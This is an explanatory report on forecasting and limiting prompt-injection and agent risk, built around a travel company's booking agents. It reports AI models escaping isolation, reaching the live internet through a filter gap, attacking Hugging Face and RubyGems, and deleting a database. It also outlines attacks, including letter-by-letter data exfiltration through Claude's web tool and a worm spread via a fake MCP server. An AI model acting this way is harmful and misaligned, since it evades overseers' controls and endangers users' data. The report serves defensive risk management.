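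*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues also used. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. New evidence about one point updates the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for AI-assisted phishing but don't calculate a final probability. For the travel company, the refund permission would be one point with arrows to h, s and q, because it lets agents do more harm, makes each event more expensive and may attract more attackers. Granting the permission would then change all three factors together, whereas the simple simulation changed only s.

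### The charge of false precision

The main objection to all these models is that they turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantifying AI risk, warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to trust a precise-looking number even when its accuracy is doubtful. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) presents a method designed for agents, but it still relies on values that experts assigned and leaves replacing them with measurements to future work. Jackson and colleagues add that security companies' reports, a major source of data, may exaggerate threats to sell products.

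They reply that a distribution avoids the false precision of a single number by showing how wide the uncertainty is. That is true only if the ranges reflect the experts' actual uncertainty. Murray, Quarks and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as they should have if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

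When estimates are explicit numbers, reviewers can find errors in them. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may differ a hundredfold in their estimates without knowing it. To test whether a reviewer would catch errors, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This was a single test with one expert, but nobody could run the same test on a list of risks labelled high, medium and low.

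Forecasts are harder to test against outcomes. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate a baseline for cybercrime damage and describe how much AI would have to help criminals to add $1 billion or $10 billion to it. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide damage, which would make those additions 0.2% and 2%. Published estimates of the total differ by far more than that, so even the larger addition would probably be undetectable in yearly figures. One company's losses are easier to count, but there are too few of them to test a forecast quickly.

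Breaking a risk into factors may also be the wrong approach. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suggested that asking experts directly about the damage would be more informative, because multiplying separate estimates could miss how attackers respond to profits and how victims respond to losses. Murray and colleagues partly concede this. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where a control would help, but they inevitably leave out some routes that an expert's overall judgement might have included.

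Doing both takes little extra work. Before showing its security staff the simulation, the travel company could ask them when they expect losses to become unacceptable. If they say six months and the simulation gives two years, either they know of a route to harm that the formula omits or they are reacting to a recent scare. The company should be able to tell which by asking for their reasons.

The shortage of experts limits both approaches. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reported that few people understand both AI and the field at risk, and that formal elicitation is expensive. They doubted that general forecasters had enough technical knowledge to take the experts' place, but thought language models were promising. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which evaluates panels of language models as estimators, cites an earlier study in which a model's ratings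 of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Even so, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out.

The objection rules out some uses of these numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and consider comparisons between risks more useful. But the objection doesn't justify refusing to estimate, because a company that grants its agents a permission is already acting as though the risk were below some level. Given the inputs, the travel company has a 50.4% chance of crossing its threshold within two years. It should report this as "about even" and publish the inputs so that others can change the ones they disagree with.

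## Setting permission limits and revising the forecast

Given an even chance of crossing the threshold within two years, someone at the travel company still has to decide whether to let its agents pay refunds, and decide again when the model, the agents or the attackers change. Without a record of which flaws it accepted and under what conditions, the company may well add the refund permission in one line of a product update, and nobody will notice that the old estimate no longer applies.

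### The flaw register

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, recommends that every company keep a register of its agents and give each one a business owner, a technical owner, a permission model, a way to shut it down, and a process for managing changes to its prompts, models and tools. Koch and Wellbrock drew these recommendations from other people's studies and standards and haven't tested them in a company. The recommendations are sensible, but a register organised by agent can hide a flaw that several agents share. A register of accepted flaws avoids this because each entry covers one flaw and lists every agent it affects.

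The travel company's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Booking agents sometimes obey instructions planted in customers' emails |
| Owners | Head of customer service (answers for losses); a security engineer (keeps the estimate current) |
| Accepted with | Reading customers' emails and changing bookings; no refunds; current model and approval settings |
| Estimate | $50,000 a year; about even odds of reaching $400,000 within two years |
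| Expires | After six months |
| If it lapses | Agents only draft booking changes, and staff make them |

The forecast can set the expiry date. In the company's simulation, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 8% within six months and 30% within a year, so the risk is much more likely to become unacceptable unnoticed with a yearly review than with a six-monthly one. The last row matters because nobody would ever have to defend an entry that renewed automatically. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a similar rule in OpenAI's own work, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation, as a goal to work towards. Half a page of documentation would be enough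 for a booking agent.

Some events should reopen an entry before it expires.

| Event | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| New tool, credential or data source | h and s, for every harmful combination it completes |
| Changed default | h, because a control may have disappeared |
| New model | p, on the old tests and some new ones |
| Near miss | Whichever estimate it contradicts |
| Far more runs than forecast | The crossing date |

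A new model needs new tests because the old ones may not cover the ways it fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. During limited internal use, it failed in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

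Near misses are easy to ignore because nothing was lost. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy proposal, describes how the company's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Spotting such signals also requires knowing who did what. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Giving each agent its own account, rather than an employee's, solves much of that problem.

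The register should also specify what happens while people are still deciding. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes OpenAI's procedure. Monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and they must pause the training run or test if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A deployer can copy the principle that an unresolved alarm stops the work, though it will have to accept some needless stops.

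### Choosing at the threshold

Suppose the travel company reaches month 12 and has to decide whether to let its agents handle refunds. On its middle estimates, it expects to lose $100,000 a year without the permission and $400,000 with it, which is its threshold. The agents would handle 50,000 refunds a year, each saving $10 of staff time, so the permission would save $500,000 a year in staff time.

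The company has several choices besides withholding the permission or accepting the risk. For $150,000 a year, it could switch to a model that follows planted instructions half as often. It could hold each refund for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it, which would prevent 80% of the extra loss but cost $40,000 to run and another $60,000 because of annoyed customers. Or it could pay an insurer $280,000 to take on half of the expected loss. All these figures are invented.

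| Choice | Value of refunds, less lost goodwill | Cost of the measure | Expected loss the company bears | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the permission | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Grant it and accept the risk | $500,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Partly fix the flaw | $500,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Make refunds reversible | $440,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | $240,000 |
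| Insure half the loss | $500,000 | $280,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |

Withholding the permission gives the lowest expected loss but the worst net result, because the company forgoes $500,000 of saved work. The hold does best, but only if staff catch enough bad refunds. It costs $100,000, including lost goodwill, so it must prevent a third of the $300,000 in extra losses to pay for itself. If staff caught the same share of bad refunds as Anthropic's testers caught of dangerous commands (13.6%), the hold would prevent about $41,000 in losses, less than it costs. The company should measure how many bad refunds its staff catch by sending fake ones through the queue before it grants the permission. The hold should also apply to large daily totals, since a thief who knows that staff check large refunds will ask for many small ones.

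If the expected loss keeps doubling every year, the company would reach its threshold again in about 16 months with the hold, in a year with the better model, and in two years without refunds.

Insurance looks like a poor choice here because the premium has to cover the insurer's costs and profit as well as the claims. It makes more sense for a company that couldn't survive a bad year, such as one in which a shared model fails everywhere at once. Such a company might want both the hold and the insurance. It should get written answers from the insurer about whether the policy covers an agent that misused a permission it legitimately held, whether a thousand small thefts count as one event, and whether the company must report each new permission. An unfavorable answer to any of these questions could leave the company with most of the risk it thought it had transferred to the insurer.

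On these figures, accepting the risk makes a profit of $100,000, even though the risk reaches the threshold. If the number of refunds rises with the agents' workload, the value of the permission will quadruple in a year while the expected loss only doubles, and managers will want a higher threshold. They may be right, but they should decide whether to raise it before they see the next estimate.

### How much access to grant

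Some argue that developers should design agents so that dangerous combinations of permissions can't arise. The best argument for this is that a fixed limit holds even if an attacker completely fools the model. In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published a brief called *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The brief distinguishes deterministic controls, such as these fixed limits, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that flags likely attacks. It advises against relying on detection alone while research on prompt injection is still maturing.

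In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built limits of this kind for MCP servers, which often run with all the privileges of the user's own account. Each server gets a list of the files, network addresses and other resources it may use, much like an Android app's permissions, and separate software enforces the list. The researchers generated these lists automatically from the servers' code and sent 96 of them to the developers. Those who replied confirmed that 80.9% were correct without changes. Enforcement added 0.6 milliseconds on average, too little to justify leaving it out. But the limits can't stop an attack that stays within the permitted resources, such as one that tricks an agent with permission to pay refunds into paying a thief.

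Fixed limits can also have holes. Willison (2026) describes one in Claude's tool for reading web pages. The tool was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that a planted instruction couldn't make Claude send out stolen data inside an invented address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site whose links let Claude spell out a user's details letter by letter, and extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. An advantage of fixed limits is that changing one rule was enough to close this hole, whereas retraining a model usually only makes an attack less likely to work.

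The main objection to permission limits is that they make agents less useful. A booking agent that can't read customers' emails can't do its job. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that keeping an agent from completing the lethal trifecta may suit higher-risk uses, and leaves deployers to weigh safety against usability. It is also interested in granting permissions for a single task and then revoking them, though it notes that this would be awkward for recurring work such as updating a calendar every day. Its brief is a useful list of controls but gives forecasters no threshold.

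Others would grant agents wide access and back it with automated checks. The case for this is strong where the realistic alternative is a tired person clicking "approve". Willison, who is skeptical of optimistic security claims, accepts that Claude Code's auto mode is better than constantly asking a human for approval. Models have also become harder to fool. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret, and about 6,000 attempts failed. The checks may not add much expense. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company's system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

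An automated check can fail without warning against an attack its designers didn't imagine. In Rehberger's attack on auto mode, Claude Code downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran innocent-looking code that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. Rehberger recommended running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach, and Willison endorses this advice. These fixed limits would still apply if the automated check failed.

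A third position is to delay deployment. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Delay is attractive because a company can usually grant a permission later, but it can't recall a leaked customer database. It is hard to decide what to wait for, though. If OpenAI is right that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, a company that waits for a complete fix will probably wait forever, and if it never runs a pilot, it will learn little about how its agents fail.

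AI developers also disagree about delaying their own work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Neither company stopped altogether.

These positions are easier to reconcile for a single permission than in general. Fixed limits are justified where one mistake would do large and permanent damage, as when an agent could send confidential contracts to strangers. Automated checks are reasonable where someone can undo the damage. Delay makes sense when nobody has yet tested the control meant to make the permission safe, and it should end when the control passes. For the travel company, passing could mean that staff cancel at least 80% of fake refunds.

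### Limits before and after an event

OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026 is a public example of a company imposing a limit after something went wrong. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run on 20 September was meant to search an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It would restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system with further attacks.

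The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the day before, says the company had moved this work offline and set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from isolated virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. Closing only the original gap would have left these open. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new controls, which include a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

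Setting conditions for restarting was good practice, and a flaw register should likewise list conditions for restoring any permission the company suspends. But OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met its conditions. It had already spent two weeks in August strengthening its systems after the Hugging Face incident, and an agent still found a way out a month later. A deployer should therefore have someone outside the agent's team approve restoring a permission. The risk doesn't carry over directly to ordinary products because, as OpenAI points out, models in development may not have finished their safety training.

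A limit set in advance is easier to enforce because nobody has to argue for it while a product is waiting to launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework, and that it therefore needed stronger safeguards for release. That level depends on what a model can do, but a company could write the same kind of rule for permissions. For example, it could bar agents from making payments until someone has tested a way to cancel those payments.

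Regulation gives a deployer less help with this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company aligned with California's frontier-AI law and the EU's code of practice, includes procedures for investigating critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. But the law and the code are aimed at companies that develop advanced models, so they don't give the travel company a limit on refunds. In its October policy proposal, OpenAI urged governments to require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This is not yet a duty, but if it became one, a company with a flaw register would find it easier to comply.

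### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is a common way to score a dated probability. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The travel company's 30% chance of crossing within a year scores 0.09 if it doesn't cross and 0.49 if it does.

One score provides almost no evidence of the forecaster's accuracy. If the company had forecast a 30% chance of a crossing for each of 20 unrelated agents, and those forecasts were right, it should expect six crossings and would have only about a 4% chance of seeing two or fewer. But few companies have 20 unrelated agents. Agents that share a model tend to fail together, so a good year for all of them is much weaker evidence than 20 separate successes.

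Forecasting the inputs as well gives faster feedback. Each quarter, the company could predict the number of runs, the success rate of a repeated attack test, the share of fake refunds that staff catch and the number of planted instructions in incoming mail. It could give each prediction a range that should contain the true figure 80% of the time. If only five of the first ten figures fall within their ranges, the ranges are probably too narrow, and so are those in the simulation. These inputs also tend to change before losses do. For example, a rise in planted instructions that the agents ignore causes no losses, but it shows that attackers have become interested.

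A forecaster can also test the method on past data, using only what people knew at the time. For example, they could take several companies' permission lists from June 2025 and see whether the method would have flagged the agent that deleted SaaStr's database the next month. SaaStr's list would have to show one database, as the team believed then, rather than what came out later. The sample also needs agents that caused no trouble, because a method could catch every disaster simply by flagging every agent. If a language model makes the estimates, its training data may include the outcome.

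Willison's forecast of a security disaster for coding agents is a useful public test. The Oxide and Friends podcast's own list, *Predictions 2026*, records it as a one-year prediction of "our own challenger disaster", with no probability. On 8 August, Willison repeated it and wrote that he would dearly like to be wrong by the end of the year. With less than a month of 2026 left, whether the forecast has come true depends on what counts as a disaster.

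The nearest match to his worst case is a worm described in *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026). It appeared in npm, the JavaScript package registry, stole developers' keys and spread through AI coding assistants using a fake MCP server. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) reports that worms in package registries had become common by October, but the ones it describes spread by stealing publishing credentials, which doesn't require an AI agent to follow any instructions. Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into new documents. This was a demonstration, reported privately to Microsoft, so it shouldn't count as realised harm.

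Willison (2026) discusses a report that OpenAI's own agents attacked RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May. The attack was serious, but it wasn't the disaster he had predicted, in which attackers would exploit the coding agents people run on their own machines.

If any worm that spreads through coding assistants counts, the prediction came true in July. None of these events qualifies on a stricter reading, which requires a prompt-injection attack with losses on the scale that "Challenger" implies. If Willison had said 70%, he would score 0.09 on the first reading and 0.49 on the second, unless a qualifying attack happens in December, so his score would depend more on the definition than on his judgement. Manifold's question about a $1 billion AI incident is easier to score because it has a probability, a deadline and a loss. Traders gave it 45% in October 2025, which will score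 about 0.30 if such an incident happens by the end of 2027 and 0.20 if it doesn't.

### Errors to look for

**Treating a lack of reported incidents as evidence of safety** is the most tempting error. One sign is a review that counts months without an incident but not the number of runs, or that includes months before the agent had its present permissions. An incident may also have happened without being reported yet. The attack on RubyGems took place in May, but the report that revealed it came out in September. A company that lowered its estimate in July because no AI developer's agents had attacked a package registry would have relied on a false premise.

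A forecaster may also **trust a saturated test**, where every recent model scores close to perfectly. Such a test can miss new kinds of attack. A reader of Willison's post pointed out that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed a planted instruction. A prompt-injection test could therefore have been entirely accurate and still have missed it. When scores stop varying, forecasters should pay for new attacks to test with.

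**Smoothing over a default change** means forecasting a smooth curve with no steps even though a vendor has announced that its agents will soon act without asking by default. The usual sign of this error is an input that jumps outside its predicted range in a single week. A vendor may give only a week's notice, so a review every six months can come too late, and someone has to read the announcements as they arrive.

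The hardest error to avoid is forgetting that heeding a warning can prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose the travel company sees the forecast, withholds the refund permission and has a quiet year. Someone will call the forecast alarmist. The company can prepare by recording a separate forecast for each possible decision. Its simulation gives a 34% chance of crossing within two years if it never grants the permission and 67% if it grants it in month 12. If it withholds the permission, only the 34% forecast can be scored, and the quiet year is no evidence against the 67% forecast.

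Willison's predictions for 2026 have the same problem, because he predicted both a disaster and that the industry would solve sandboxing that year, which would make the disaster less likely. By granting a permission in stages, a company can learn something about what would have happened if it had decided differently. If half of the travel company's agents, chosen at random, could pay refunds from March and the rest from September, the difference in near misses between the two groups over those six months would show how much of the danger came from the permission.
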